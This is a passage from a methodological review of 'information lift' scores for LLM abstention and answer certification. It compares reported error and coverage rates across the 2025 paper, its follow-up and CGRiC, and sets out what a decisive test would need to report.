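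The results differ on ordinary biomedical questions. At a 2% error rate among answered questions, the model answers 77.1% of BioASQ questions with lift and 64.9% with entropy. It answers about 1.5% of all questions wrongly with lift and about 1.3% with entropy, so using entropy results in slightly fewer errors overall but more abstention.

The test also contains no correct answers. A system that never answers would block all 100 errors, and one that abstained at random on 96% of questions would block about 96 of them. Interpreting the result requires knowing how often lift, at the same threshold, rejects correct answers to which the model gave a probability above 0.7, and the paper doesn't report this. The method would be very good at finding confident errors if that rate were 20%, but nearly useless if it were 90%.

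### Later evidence

In their follow-up paper, *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) let a model stop writing once it has accumulated enough lift. They report that 13.2% to 22.7% of the high-lift outputs were incorrect. Adding a separate check, such as a calculator for arithmetic or a comparison with retrieved documents, lowered this to 10.9%. They state that the method certifies sufficient information relative to the skeleton and doesn't control factual errors.

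The follow-up's rule decides when to stop, not whether to answer, and stopping early may itself make some answers wrong, so the follow-up isn't a replication. But both papers use HotpotQA. On that dataset, 68.9% of the outputs that Shihab and colleagues stopped by lift were correct, about the same as the 69.8% for a simple rule that stops when the answer no longer changes. A model with 68.9% accuracy could answer at most 70.3% of questions at a 2% error rate, but the earlier paper reports 78.4%. The follow-up used GPT-4 and two smaller LLaMA-2 models, so part of the difference may come from the models.

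*CGRiC* (ICML 2026) breaks a response into claims and uses lift statistics to bound the risk of each. When the combined risk is too high, it repairs the doubtful claim instead of withholding the whole response. It reports 31% less abstention than methods that accept or reject whole responses. The repairs alone could account for much of that reduction, so the figure doesn't show that lift ranks answers better than other scores.

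In the same researchers' 2026 experiments, lift received no certificate at a 10% target on either question-answering dataset. Those datasets differ from the eight used in 2025, so the results don't refute the earlier ones, but they make 77% coverage at a 2% error rate look less likely to hold on other datasets.

The first version of the 2025 paper states that code will be released on acceptance, and the later version names a library called certify-llm. The library appears to have no public repository, and no independent group seems to have repeated the experiment.

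### What a decisive test would report

A convincing test would report the model's accuracy on each dataset when it answers every question, as judged by a named grader that people have checked. For each method, it would also report how many questions the model answered, how many it got wrong, and the full risk-coverage curve. It would use exact binomial calibration for all the scores, so that any difference in coverage came from the ranking.

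Measuring an error rate near 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 answered questions per method. HotpotQA and SciQA are large enough for this if most of their questions go into the test set, but HumanEval-lite isn't.

The test should also include the answer's log-probability under the full model as a separate score, to show whether the skeleton adds anything by comparison. For the high-stakes cases, the researchers could match each confident error with a correct answer of similar confidence and report how many of each the system withholds.
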